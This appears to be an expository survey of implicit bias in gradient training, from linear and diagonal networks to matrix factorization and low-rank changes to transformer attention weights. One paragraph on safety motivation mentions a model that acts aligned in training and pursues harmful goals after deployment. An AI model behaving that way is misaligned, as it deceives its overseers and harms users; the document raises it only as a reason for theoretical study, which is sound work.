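# Implicit bias of transformers in function space, and whether it can be characterized for low-rank perturbations of random initializations

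## What it means to characterize implicit bias in function space

A neural network is a formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to lower the error on a set of examples. The standard procedure, gradient descent, calculates how the error would respond to a small change in each weight, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error fastest. Gradient flow is the same procedure in the limit of infinitely small steps, which makes the mathematics easier. Most modern networks are *overparameterized*, meaning they have enough weights to fit the training data in many different ways, and these fits can give different outputs on inputs outside the data.

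*Implicit bias* is a training procedure's preference for some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, even though the training error contains no penalty that favors them. Researchers have worked out this preference exactly for some linear models, some shallow networks and some infinitely wide ones. There is no general result for the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A restricted version of the problem may be easier. In some transformers, the trained weights equal the random starting weights plus a low-rank matrix, and the question is whether that structure is enough to identify the function that training produces.

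### Weights and functions

A network's architecture and its full list of weights $\theta$ together determine the function $f_\theta$ that it computes. The *function space* of a model is the set of all input-output maps it can compute, regardless of which weights compute them.

Different settings of a model's weights can give the same function. In the model $f(x) = abx$, with weights $a$ and $b$, the settings $(2, 3)$ and $(1, 6)$ both multiply the input by six. Real networks have this redundancy throughout. For example, a ReLU unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so doubling the weights that lead into the unit and halving the weights that lead out leaves the network's function unchanged.

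Many functions also fit the same dataset, which is the more troubling problem. The lecture notes *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) illustrate it with random labels. Networks can fit even random labels with perfect training accuracy, so the limits on what they can compute rule out almost no way of labeling the training data. Yet the same networks do well on new examples when the labels are real. Many solutions with zero training error would do badly on new examples, and these tend to have large weights. Gradient descent tends to end at solutions with small weights, even when the training objective doesn't penalize large ones.

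*Implicit Biases* (Montúfar, 2024) depicts a parameter space and a function space side by side, each with its own set of perfect fits. Gradient descent runs in parameter space, but anyone who uses the network sees only the resulting function.

### The smallest example

Take the linear model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and a single training example, $x = (1, 2)$ with target $y = 5$. The model fits whenever $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$, which is a whole line of solutions in the plane of weights. The squared error is $(w_1 + 2w_2 - 5)^2$, and its gradient is

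$$2\,(w_1 + 2w_2 - 5)\,(1, 2).$$

The gradient is a multiple of $(1, 2)$ for any weights, so gradient descent can only move the weights along that direction.

If training starts at $(0, 0)$, the weights have the form $(t, 2t)$. They fit the data when $5t = 5$, so training ends at $(1, 2)$. If training starts at $(3, 0)$, the weights have the form $(3 + t, 2t)$. They fit when $3 + 5t = 5$, so training ends at $(3.4, 0.8)$. The weights move perpendicular to the line of solutions, so each run ends at the solution nearest its starting point.

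On the input $(2, -1)$, the first trained model outputs 0 and the second outputs $6.8 - 0.8 = 6$. The untrained model at $(3, 0)$ also output 6 on that input. Training on this datum cannot change that output, because $(2, -1)$ is perpendicular to $(1, 2)$. Both trained models have zero training error, and they disagree only because they started from different weights.

The argument works in any number of dimensions. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, state it as follows: if gradient descent on a linear model reaches zero error from $w_0$, it reaches

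$$\arg\min_w \|w - w_0\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \langle w, x_i\rangle = y_i \text{ for every } i.$$

As in the proof above, every gradient is a combination of the training inputs, so the weights always equal $w_0$ plus such a combination, and exactly one solution has that form. The result does not depend on the step size, on whether training uses random subsets of the data, or on the loss function, as long as the loss has a unique finite minimum for each example. *Direction Matters* (2020) gives the same explanation for stochastic gradient descent, which never changes the part of the weights orthogonal to the data.

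The endpoint is harder to characterize for other training procedures. Gunasekar and colleagues reuse the input $(1, 2)$, with target 1, for mirror descent, a relative of gradient descent that measures step size in a different geometry. With an entropy-based geometry and one common form of momentum, the endpoint depends on the momentum setting. Steepest descent in a general norm need not reach the solution nearest the start in that norm, even with infinitely small steps. Implicit bias therefore depends on both the model and the training procedure, and it may have no simple formula.

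The linear model also differs from networks in that each choice of $w$ gives a different function, so a statement about the nearest weights is already a statement about functions.

### What a full answer would be

A full characterization names a functional $R$, a rule that assigns a number to every function, such that the trained function solves

$$\min_f R(f) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x_i) = y_i \text{ for every } i.$$

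Often the right quantity is $R(f - f_0)$, where $f_0$ is the function the network computes before training. The linear example has this form, with $R$ the length of the weight vector. $R$ must be fixed before the labels are known, since otherwise one could get a true but useless characterization by assigning zero to whatever function training produced and infinity to all others.

*Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* calls such an $R$ a complexity measure, formally any ordering of the predictors, such as by polynomial degree or number of nonzero weights. Minimizing $R$ is a good idea only when the true predictor is low in the ordering. If we knew $R$, we would therefore know on which problems to expect a network to generalize.

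Jin and Montúfar (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*, give an answer of this kind for a real network, a ReLU network with a single input and one wide hidden layer of $n$ units. After a straight-line adjustment of the labels, the trained function lies within order $n^{-1/2}$ of a particular function through the data, the one whose second derivative differs least from that of $f_0$ in a weighted sum of squares. The weighting depends only on the probability distribution of the initial weights. Someone could draw the curve from this description without ever seeing the network's weights, and transformer results should be held to the same standard.

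### The kernel regime

Jin and Montúfar get there by way of an approximation that turns a network into a linear model. Expand the network around its starting weights and drop everything past the first-order term:

$$f(x; \theta) \approx f(x; \theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x; \theta_0) \cdot (\theta - \theta_0).$$

The right-hand side is linear in $\theta$, though it can be a complicated function of $x$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x; \theta_0)$ is a fixed list of features of $x$ and takes the place of the raw input in the small example. Training is in the *kernel regime* when the weights move so little that this approximation stays accurate throughout. The name comes from the kernel $K(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f(x; \theta_0) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x'; \theta_0)$, which measures how similar two inputs are in terms of those features.

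The nearest-solution result then applies directly, and here it can be restated in terms of functions. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks*, prove that the endpoint can be described equivalently as the fit with weights nearest $\theta_0$ or as the fit nearest $f_0$ in the kernel norm. The kernel norm of a function $h$ is the length of the shortest weight change $v$ with $\nabla_\theta f(x; \theta_0) \cdot v = h(x)$ for all $x$. The implicit bias is therefore completely characterized by $R(f - f_0) = \|f - f_0\|_K$.

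They also isolate what the random start contributes. The trained function equals the fit from a zero start, plus $f_0$, minus the fit that a zero start would give to $f_0$'s own values on the training inputs. In the two-weight example, the zero-start fit is $(1, 2)$ and the initial function is $(3, 0)$, which outputs 3 on the datum. A zero start trained to output 3 would end at $(0.6, 1.2)$, so the formula gives $(1, 2) + (3, 0) - (0.6, 1.2) = (3.4, 0.8)$, as before. If the initial functions average to zero over random draws, the difference between $f_0$ and the zero-start fit to its values adds to the expected error on new inputs. Zhang and colleagues propose an initialization that cancels $f_0$ without changing the kernel. Their result is for regression. With the cross-entropy loss that language models use, the minimum lies at infinite weights, and the linearization breaks down before training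 gets there.

Whether a network trains in the kernel regime depends largely on scale. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, show that the size of the initial weights controls the transition between the kernel regime and a "rich" one with different biases. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, reproduce an experiment that shows both regimes. They train a network of 200 ReLU units to match a target network of three. When they multiply the larger network's output by 30, the loss falls while the inner weights hardly move. When they multiply it by 0.1, the weights grow and cluster around the three directions the target network uses.

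The second outcome is *feature learning*, in which the internal features change enough to alter what the model can learn. The kernel regime excludes this by construction, and Simon and colleagues note that linearized models often predict that networks need far more data than they actually do. But they also cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model is nearly linear, so the kernel answer may partly apply to transformers.

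A *random-feature model* has the form $f(x) = a \cdot \sigma(W_0 x)$, where $\sigma$ is the nonlinearity, the inner weights $W_0$ stay at their random initial values, and only the output weights $a$ are trained. The model is exactly linear in $a$, so the nearest-solution theorem holds without approximation. *Algorithmic capabilities of random transformers* reports that transformers with a random interior can do modular arithmetic, decimal addition and parenthesis balancing, given a suitable encoding of the inputs and outputs. Learning the input encoding, however, takes them outside the strictly linear case.

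### An attention head and its low-rank change

The next step up from leaving $W_0$ alone is to change it slightly, in a sense defined using singular values. Any matrix is a sum of terms $\sigma_k a_k b_k^\top$, where the $a_k$ are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the $b_k$. Each term is an *outer product*, a column times a row. The nonnegative numbers $\sigma_k$ are the *singular values*, and the *rank* is the number of them that are nonzero. The *nuclear norm* is the sum of the singular values. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is also the ordinary length of the matrix read as one long vector.

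A nuclear-norm penalty can favor the lower-rank of two matrices that have the same Frobenius penalty. For example, a matrix with singular values 2 and 0 and one with singular values $\sqrt2$ and $\sqrt2$ both have Frobenius norm 2, but their nuclear norms are 2 and about 2.83.

A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, each represented by a vector of $d$ numbers. Stack the vectors as the rows of a matrix $X$. One attention head computes

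$$\mathrm{head}(X) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{X\, W_Q W_K^\top X^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right) X\, W_V .$$

$W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are the query, key and value weights, and $d_k$ is the number of columns in $W_Q$ and $W_K$. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of the bracket is a score for how strongly token $i$ attends to token $j$. Softmax exponentiates the scores and rescales each row to sum to one. For each token, the head then outputs an average of the value vectors (the rows of $XW_V$), weighted by that token's row. Vaswani and colleagues divide by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because dot products grow large when the vectors have many entries, and they suspected that large scores make softmax's gradients almost vanish. Another matrix combines the outputs of several heads, and a two-layer ReLU network then processes each token separately.

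The query and key weights affect the function only through their product $W_{KQ} = W_Q W_K^\top$, the *key-query matrix*. As in the $abx$ example, many pairs of factors give the same product and hence the same function. In the base model that Vaswani and colleagues trained, $d = 512$ and $d_k = 64$, so $W_{KQ}$ is a 512-by-512 matrix of rank at most 64 even before training.

A *low-rank perturbation* replaces a random weight matrix $W_0$ by

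$$W = W_0 + UV^\top,$$

where $U$ and $V$ have only a few columns. (This $V$ has nothing to do with the value weights.) The formula can apply to any weight matrix in the network: query, key, value, output or feed-forward. If the query weights change by rank $r$ and the key weights change by rank $r$, the key-query matrix changes by rank at most $2r$.

Adding a rank-one change $uv^\top$ to the key-query matrix adds $(x_i \cdot u)(v \cdot x_j)$ to the score between tokens $x_i$ and $x_j$, before the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$. The score rises when $x_i$'s component along $u$ and $x_j$'s component along $v$ have the same sign, which tends to make token $i$ attend more to token $j$. The score falls when the signs differ and keeps its random value when either component is zero. With $d = 512$, specifying the change takes 1,024 numbers, while the full matrix has 262,144 entries.

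An empirical reason to study this form comes from *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (2023), which describes trained transformer weights as a low-rank perturbation of the initial ones, produced by the training dynamics without any constraint on rank. A low-rank perturbation can still be large. The vectors $u$ and $v$ can be long enough for their term to far exceed every random score, and the kernel regime's approximation would then fail. Any characterization would therefore have to rely on $UV^\top$ having few degrees of freedom, and on the possibility that a large random $W_0$ matters only through its probability distribution and the initial function $f_0$, as the initial weights do in Jin and Montúfar's theorem.

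### Weights, directions and tendencies

Most existing theorems about attention concern its weights. For example, *Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax Attention* (2024) shows that when key and query are separate matrices, which the proof assumes are diagonal, gradient flow minimizes the nuclear norm of their product among matrices that separate the useful tokens from the rest. When a single matrix replaces the product, gradient flow minimizes the Frobenius norm instead. With full-size factors, the two models can compute the same functions, so the function space alone does not determine which norm gradient flow minimizes.

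The theorem is closer to a functional than it might look, because the head depends on its query and key weights only through their product. But it doesn't translate matrices into functions on sequences. One way to do so is through the representation cost, the smallest weight penalty with which an architecture can compute a given function, though a bound on weights gives a usable $R$ only after someone has worked out that cost.

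Some biases in weights have no counterpart in function space. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) studies a value matrix multiplied by a softmax. Suppose the output should be the average of two value vectors. The softmax can put weight one half on each, or all its weight on one position whose value vector equals the average. Gradient flow drives the softmax toward concentrated solutions even when many spread-out ones represent the same predictor. This bias affects the model's internals, but at this level of description it doesn't favor one function over another.

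Another group of results gives only the direction in which weights grow. With a logistic loss on separable classes, no finite weights reach zero loss, so the weights grow without bound. Gunasekar and colleagues therefore study the limit of $w_t / \|w_t\|$ instead of $w_t$. This direction is enough to determine a linear classifier's decision boundary, and gradient descent converges to the boundary with the widest margin between the classes.

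*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) gives an analogous result for attention on a task where the model must find a matching earlier token and copy from it. Under explicit technical assumptions, the key-query matrix aligns with a max-margin solution $\hat W_{KQ}$ while its norm grows like $\tfrac12 \|\hat W_{KQ}\|_F \log \tau$ after $\tau$ steps. In the limit, attention on the true match becomes all-or-nothing. Any fixed starting matrix $W_0$ would become a vanishing share of the total, but very slowly, since after a million steps the leading term is only about seven times $\|\hat W_{KQ}\|_F$. A theorem about the limit can therefore ignore $W_0$, even though it is still present in the weights of a model that stops training at a realistic time.

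Observed tendencies are an even weaker form of characterization. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that randomly initialized transformers favor certain hidden dimensions across diverse random inputs, and that trained models keep a weak but measurable trace of this pattern. This is decent evidence that initialization matters for transformers as well as for two-weight models, but it does not identify a particular function or provide a minimization problem to solve.

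### The open problem and why it matters for safety

Simon and colleagues published a list of ten open directions for deep learning theory in April 2026. In Open Direction 3, they ask: "Does deep learning implicitly minimize some notion of functional complexity?" They note that the idea of a bias toward simple functions has many names, including simplicity bias and spectral bias, but that precise versions exist only in highly specific settings. If there is a general answer, they ask whether it involves the length of the shortest program, the size of a circuit, a norm of the weights, or some other notion of complexity. They also ask where the minimization is exact and where it is only approximate, and whether the sparse features and circuits that interpretability researchers find inside networks are the form its solutions take.

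For a transformer with weights $W_0 + UV^\top$, the more specific question is whether the trained function minimizes some $R$ that depends on the distribution of $W_0$ and perhaps on $f_0$, but not on the labels. This is difficult to answer because $U$ and $V$ are learned from those labels, so the features depend partly on the labels too. In the kernel regime, the features are fixed and the labels affect only how they are combined.

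The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a practical reason to want an answer. Its research agenda, *Learning Theory*, starts from the observation that training data cover only a narrow slice of inputs, so infinitely many functions match the data but differ elsewhere. Which of them a model learns depends on its inductive biases, a broader term than implicit bias that also includes architecture, explicit penalties and the order of the training data. In the worst case, a model behaves just like an aligned one throughout training and pursues harmful goals once deployed. Training error cannot distinguish the two models, just as it could not distinguish $(1, 2)$ from $(3.4, 0.8)$. One of the agenda's questions is how much such behavior depends on the randomness of the initialization, which for a transformer means how much $W_0$ still affects the learned function.

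## Linear models with multiplied weights: sparsity, low rank and the limits of norms

The model $f(x) = abx$ is linear in $x$ but not in its weights, since the effect of changing $a$ depends on $b$. The same is true of larger networks that only multiply by weights and add. These networks compute only linear functions, but gradient descent on them can reach a different fit from the one the nearest-solution theorem gives for a plain linear model. Attention contains such a product of weights in its key-query matrix $W_Q W_K^\top$, so we need to know which parts of the theory depend on the product and which depend on the rest of the model being linear.

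### Diagonal networks

Woodworth and colleagues solve the simplest case completely. They write each coefficient of a linear model as a difference of two squares:

$$f(x) = \sum_i \beta_i x_i, \qquad \beta_i = p_i^2 - m_i^2 .$$

All the weights $p_i$ and $m_i$ start at the same value $\alpha$, so the network starts at the zero function. The network is called a *diagonal linear network* because it amounts to a two-layer network with diagonal weight matrices.

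Take one training example, and let $r = f(x) - y$ be the current error. Gradient flow on $r^2$ gives

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = -4r x_i\, p_i, \qquad \frac{dm_i}{dt} = 4r x_i\, m_i .$$

Each weight changes at a rate proportional to its own size, so the weights grow or shrink exponentially. Let $\nu$ stand for $-8$ times the error accumulated over training. Then $p_i = \alpha e^{\nu x_i/2}$ and $m_i = \alpha e^{-\nu x_i/2}$, and therefore

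$$\beta_i = \alpha^2\left(e^{\nu x_i} - e^{-\nu x_i}\right) = 2\alpha^2 \sinh(\nu x_i).$$

With several examples, the same formula holds with $\nu x_i$ replaced by a combination of the $i$-th entries of all the training inputs. Equivalently, the numbers $\operatorname{arcsinh}(\beta_i / 2\alpha^2)$ form a combination of the training inputs. The minimum of a convex penalty, subject to fitting the data, occurs exactly where the gradient of the penalty is such a combination. So the penalty must be the function whose derivative in $\beta_i$ is $\operatorname{arcsinh}(\beta_i/2\alpha^2)$, and integrating gives

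$$Q_\alpha(\beta) = \alpha^2 \sum_i q\!\left(\frac{\beta_i}{\alpha^2}\right), \qquad q(z) = 2 - \sqrt{4 + z^2} + z \operatorname{arcsinh}\frac z2 .$$

If training reaches zero error, the result is the exact fit with the smallest $Q_\alpha$. For small $z$, $q(z)$ is about $z^2/4$, so a large $\alpha$ gives the $\ell_2$ norm, the ordinary length of $\beta$. For large $z$, $q(z)$ grows like $|z|\log|z|$. As $\alpha$ shrinks, the logarithmic factors for the different coefficients become nearly equal, which gives the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of absolute values.

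On the datum $x = (1, 2)$, $y = 5$ from the previous section, the formula gives $\beta_2/\beta_1 = \sinh(2\nu)/\sinh(\nu) = 2\cosh\nu$. This ratio is 2 when $\nu$ is near zero and grows without bound as $\nu$ does. Solving for $\nu$ at several starting scales gives these trained functions:

| Starting scale $\alpha$ | Trained $(\beta_1, \beta_2)$ | Output on $(2, -1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| very large | (1, 2) | 0 |
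| 1 | (0.92, 2.04) | −0.19 |
| 0.1 | (0.155, 2.42) | −2.11 |
| 0.01 | (0.016, 2.49) | −2.46 |
| toward 0 | (0, 2.5) | −2.5 |

The solution in every row fits the data point, and every run started from the zero function. Changing only the scale of the weights changes the solution from the shortest to the sparsest.

The solution can approach the sparse limit very slowly as $\alpha$ shrinks. In the table, $\beta_1$ shrinks in proportion to $\alpha$, but if the input were $(1, 1.1)$, it would shrink only like $\alpha^{0.18}$, and halving it would require an $\alpha$ about 45 times smaller. Woodworth and colleagues' general guarantee for the $\ell_1$ solution needs an exponentially small $\alpha$, while a polynomially large $\alpha$ is enough to approximate the $\ell_2$ solution. Replacing the squares with $D$-th powers for $D \ge 3$, which corresponds to a deeper network, leads to the same two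 limits, but a polynomially small $\alpha$ is then enough for $\ell_1$.

The difference matters when few inputs are relevant. If only $r$ of $d$ true coefficients are nonzero and the inputs are Gaussian, the $\ell_1$ solution generalizes from roughly $r\log d$ examples, while the $\ell_2$ solution needs a number proportional to $d$.

Woodworth and colleagues also let each coordinate start at its own value $\alpha w_{0,i}$. For large $\alpha$, the penalty becomes proportional to $\sum_i \beta_i^2 / w_{0,i}^2$, so coefficients with larger starting weights are penalized less. For small $\alpha$, the penalty is the $\ell_1$ norm regardless of the $w_{0,i}$. For intermediate $\alpha$, the penalty still has an exact formula, which depends on the starting weights but not on the labels. A random start therefore does not by itself prevent the kind of characterization that transformers lack.

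When weights multiply each other, training does not, in general, find the zero-error weights nearest the start, so distance in weight space is a poor guide to the solution it reaches. Woodworth and colleagues compute the penalty that choosing the nearest weights would imply. It agrees with $Q_\alpha$ in both limits but differs in between, and it approaches $\ell_1$ much sooner as $\alpha$ falls.

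### Convolution and sparsity in frequency

A convolutional layer slides one filter along its input instead of giving each position separate weights. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, study networks with $L - 1$ such layers, a fully connected output and no nonlinearity. The filters are as long as the input and wrap around at its ends. In the Fourier basis, which describes a signal by its frequencies, each convolution becomes a separate multiplication at every frequency:

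$$\hat\beta_k = \hat w_{1,k}\,\hat w_{2,k} \cdots \hat w_{L,k}.$$

So the network is a diagonal network in the frequency domain. The task is classification of separable data with the exponential loss, so again only the direction of $\beta$ settles. With two layers, that direction solves

$$\min_\beta \|\hat\beta\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_n \langle \beta, x_n\rangle \ge 1 \text{ for every } n .$$

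With $L$ layers the penalty becomes

$$\|\hat\beta\|_{2/L} = \Big(\sum_k |\hat\beta_k|^{2/L}\Big)^{L/2},$$

which favors sparsity more strongly as $L$ grows. The exponent comes from the cheapest way to form a product. If $L$ numbers multiply to $b$, their squares sum to at least $L|b|^{2/L}$, with equality when all have the same magnitude. In a fully connected linear network with one output, by contrast, the limit is the ordinary $\ell_2$ max-margin direction at every depth, even though both architectures can compute exactly the same functions.

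If the only training point is $(1, 2)$, with a positive label, the fully connected network converges to the direction $(1, 2)$. The two-layer convolutional network instead favors the separator whose Fourier coefficients have the smallest $\ell_1$ norm at a fixed margin. With two entries, these coefficients are $(\beta_1 + \beta_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(\beta_1 - \beta_2)/\sqrt2$. Only the first is nonzero in the minimizer, so the network converges to the direction $(1, 1)$. The input $(2, -1)$ lies on the first classifier's boundary and on the positive side of the second's.

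For more than two layers the result is weaker, because the penalty is no longer convex. Gunasekar and colleagues show only that the direction is a first-order stationary point, where no small feasible move improves the penalty at first order. In this example $(-1, 1)$ is also such a point, and it puts $(2, -1)$ in the negative class, so the theorem does not determine the label of $(2, -1)$. All the results assume that the loss reaches zero and that the weights and gradients converge in direction.

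The effect of depth depends on the loss function. With squared loss and a small initialization, a diagonal network approaches the minimum-$\ell_1$-norm solution at every depth, but with exponential loss, depth changes the penalty. Cross-entropy behaves more like the exponential loss when the model can classify its training data perfectly.

### The nuclear norm of a product

Replace products of numbers by a product of matrices, $M = AB^\top$. The cheapest factors of a given $M$ have a total squared size determined by its nuclear norm:

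$$\min_{AB^\top = M} \tfrac12\left(\|A\|_F^2 + \|B\|_F^2\right) = \|M\|_* .$$

The proof is short. Write $M = \sum_k \sigma_k a_k b_k^\top$ as in the previous section. For any factors,

$$\sigma_k = a_k^\top M b_k = (A^\top a_k)\cdot(B^\top b_k) \le \tfrac12\left(\|A^\top a_k\|^2 + \|B^\top b_k\|^2\right).$$

The $a_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors, so the terms $\|A^\top a_k\|^2$ sum to at most $\|A\|_F^2$. Likewise, the terms $\|B^\top b_k\|^2$ sum to at most $\|B\|_F^2$. Summing over $k$ therefore shows that $\tfrac12(\|A\|_F^2 + \|B\|_F^2)$ is at least the nuclear norm of $M$. The two are equal when the nonzero columns of $A$ are $\sqrt{\sigma_k}\,a_k$ and the corresponding columns of $B$ are $\sqrt{\sigma_k}\,b_k$. The factors need at least as many columns as the rank of $M$.

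The nuclear norm is therefore the representation cost of the linear map $M$ in a two-layer linear network. Training with an explicit penalty on the squared weights favors maps with small nuclear norm, provided it finds the global minimum. This does not show whether gradient descent does the same without a penalty.

In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017) fit a matrix $M$ to linear measurements $y_i = \langle S_i, M\rangle$, each a weighted sum of the entries of an unknown matrix. In matrix completion, each measurement reveals one entry. They set $M = AA^\top$, with $A$ large enough not to restrict the rank of $M$, and trained $A$ by gradient flow starting from $M = \alpha M_{\text{init}}$, where $M_{\text{init}}$ is any full-rank matrix. They conjectured that if the result of training to the end converges, as $\alpha \to 0$, to a matrix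 that fits the data, then that matrix has the smallest nuclear norm among all positive semidefinite fits (symmetric matrices with no negative eigenvalues).

They proved this for training that starts at $\alpha I$ with measurement matrices that commute ($S_iS_j = S_jS_i$). Then $M(t) = e^{Z} M(0)\, e^{Z}$, where $Z$ is a combination of the $S_i$, so the eigenvalues grow exponentially, as the coefficients of a diagonal network do. When the measurements do not commute, $e^{S_1}e^{S_2}$ differs from $e^{S_1 + S_2}$, and $M(t)$ depends on the order in which training corrects its errors. Measurements of single entries generally do not commute, so the proof does not cover most matrix completion problems.

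### Learning one rank at a time

Experiments cast doubt on the conjecture before anyone refuted it. In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) completed random 100-by-100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10, using products of two, three and four matrices. With many observed entries, every method recovered the true matrix, so the results could not distinguish a preference for low nuclear norm from a preference for low rank. With few observed entries, gradient descent found solutions with a higher nuclear norm than necessary and a lower effective rank, a smoothed count of the significant singular values. The effect was stronger for deeper products.

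They also derived how the singular values move. For a product of $N$ matrices under gradient flow,

$$\frac{d\sigma_k}{dt} = N\, \sigma_k^{\,2 - 2/N}\, g_k ,$$

where $g_k$ is the rate at which the loss falls as $\sigma_k$ increases. At depth 1 the size of $\sigma_k$ has no effect on its speed. At depth 2, under the same $g_k$, a singular value of 0.01 moves 100 times more slowly than one of 1, and at depth 3 about 460 times more slowly. Large singular values run ahead while small ones barely move. The derivation assumes *balanced* factors, meaning that neighboring factors satisfy $W_{j+1}^\top W_{j+1} = W_j W_j^\top$ at the start, which is nearly true when all the weights are close to zero.

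Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, give an example with a complete solution. Suppose the data reveal a whole target matrix with eigenvalues $\mu_i$, and $AA^\top$ starts at $\alpha I$. Then the fitted eigenvalues are

$$\sigma_i(t) = \mu_i \left[\,1 + \left(\frac{\mu_i}{\alpha} - 1\right) e^{-2\mu_i t}\right]^{-1},$$

and each jumps from near zero to near $\mu_i$ around time $\log(1/\alpha)/(2\mu_i)$. For eigenvalues 4 and 1 and $\alpha = 10^{-6}$, the jumps come at about 1.7 and 6.9. At time 3 the fitted eigenvalues are about 4.0 and 0.0004, so for a while the matrix has essentially rank one.

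Training ends at the target anyway when the whole matrix is observed, but with partial observations it can stop as soon as some low-rank matrix fits them. Li and colleagues call the process *greedy low-rank learning*. The matrix grows from zero along the single direction that lowers the loss fastest and settles at a rank-one stationary point. If that point doesn't fit the data as well as possible, training adds a small component in the new steepest direction, settles at a matrix of rank at most two, and so on. They prove that gradient flow from a vanishingly small initialization follows the first phase when the steepest direction is unique, but later phases need further technical assumptions. In experiments on a 20-by-20 matrix of rank 3 with 30% of its entries observed, gradient descent's path approached the greedy path as the initialization shrank.

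This is enough to refute the conjecture. Consider completing a symmetric 4-by-4 matrix with a large number $R$ among its known entries:

$$\begin{pmatrix} ? & ? & 1 & R\\ ? & ? & R & ?\\ 1 & R & ? & ?\\ R & ? & ? & ? \end{pmatrix}.$$

The outer product of $(1, R, 1, R)$ with itself is a rank-one matrix that fits the data and has nuclear norm $2R^2 + 2$. A rank-two matrix also fits, with nuclear norm only $4R$. For $R = 100$, the rank-one matrix has norm 20,002 and the rank-two matrix has norm 400, but gradient flow from a vanishingly small initialization converges to the rank-one matrix.

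Greedy learning identifies the trained function, but it doesn't give the functional $R(f)$ that a full characterization requires (this $R$ is unrelated to the number $R$ above). One has to run the greedy procedure on the labels to find out which function training produces. Minimizing rank describes the procedure only approximately, since a greedy search can end at a higher rank than necessary.

### A problem in which every norm grows

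Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, found a smaller problem that is worse for norms. Three entries of a 2-by-2 matrix are known:

$$\begin{pmatrix} x & 1\\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Any value of $x$ fits. The nuclear, Frobenius and spectral norms are all smallest at $x = 0$, where both singular values equal 1. At $x = 10$ the singular values are about 10.1 and 0.1, so the matrix is close to rank one even though its nuclear norm has risen from 2 to 10.2. No solution has rank one, since the determinant is always $-1$.

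Under gradient flow from balanced factors, the determinant of the product never changes sign. Suppose it starts positive. As the loss falls, the off-diagonal entries approach 1 and the lower-right entry approaches 0, so the determinant can stay positive only if $x$ times the lower-right entry exceeds roughly 1. So $x$ must grow without bound. Razin and Cohen prove that, at any depth of two or more, every norm and every quasi-norm (which satisfies a weaker triangle inequality) grows at least in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\text{loss}}$, while the effective rank falls toward 1.

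For the usual symmetric random initializations, the determinant is positive with probability one half, and shrinking the initialization does not change its sign. In the diagonal network, by contrast, the relative sizes of the initial weights stop mattering in the small-initialization limit.

Razin and Cohen's proof that the loss reaches zero covers only two factors starting from a scaled identity, and they rely on experiments for other cases. Their example does not strictly contradict the nuclear-norm conjecture, which assumes that a limit exists, but it does rule out norm minimization as a general account. This conclusion does not depend on the known entry being exactly 0. If the entry is a small nonzero number, their lower bounds on the norms become finite but can still be far above the minimum.

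Wang and Chou (2026), in *Stability of Low-Rank Implicit Regularization in Perturbed Deep Matrix Factorization*, study gradient descent with finite steps when the target matrix is fully observed but contains an added error. Without the error, if the target's eigenvalues are sufficiently separated, the effective rank of the product stays close to that of the best rank-$L$ approximation to the target for a stretch of training. In the example with eigenvalues 4 and 1, this stretch is the interval between the two jumps. They prove that this low-rank phase survives a controlled perturbation, and they bound how far its endpoints shift. The theorem does not cover a large random $W_0$, because the perturbation is in the data and the weights still start from a multiple of the identity.

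### What carries over to the key-query matrix

The nuclear-norm identity also holds for softmax attention, because it is algebraic and softmax acts only after the query and key weights have been multiplied into $W_{KQ}$. At a global minimum, weight decay on the two factors is therefore equivalent to a nuclear-norm penalty on $W_{KQ}$, among matrices of rank at most $d_k$. If $W_{KQ} = W_0 + UV^\top$, this penalty favors a low nuclear norm for the whole sum and does not specifically favor a low-rank change $UV^\top$.

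Arora and colleagues' equation for the singular values also holds for any analytic loss, including smooth losses computed through softmax. If the other weights are fixed and the query and key factors are balanced, components of $W_{KQ}$ with large singular values should grow faster than those with small ones. The first phase of greedy learning should also still occur, since it requires only a smooth loss near zero and a unique direction of steepest descent. Query and key weights that start near zero would then grow first along a single pair of directions, much as *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* describes.

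The later phases of the argument do not hold for softmax attention. Li and colleagues assume that the loss is convex in the product matrix, which guarantees that every stationary point of the factorized problem is either a global minimum or a saddle that training can escape. Because attention scores pass through softmax before the loss is computed, this convexity generally fails, and gradient flow could converge to a low-rank matrix that does not fit the data.

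Unlike in linear models, different attention matrices can also produce the same function. Adding the same number to every score in a row leaves softmax's output unchanged. So if all token vectors have the same component along some direction $v$, adding $uv^\top$ to $W_{KQ}$ changes its nuclear norm but not the function. The relevant norm for a function is then the smallest nuclear norm among the matrices that produce it.

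In classification, the outcome of training may depend less on the initialization. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) notes that for matrix factorization with exponential loss, the direction of training relates to a nuclear-norm maximum margin regardless of initialization, under assumptions about convergence. Both this result and the nuclear-norm theorems for softmax attention concern the limit of infinite training.

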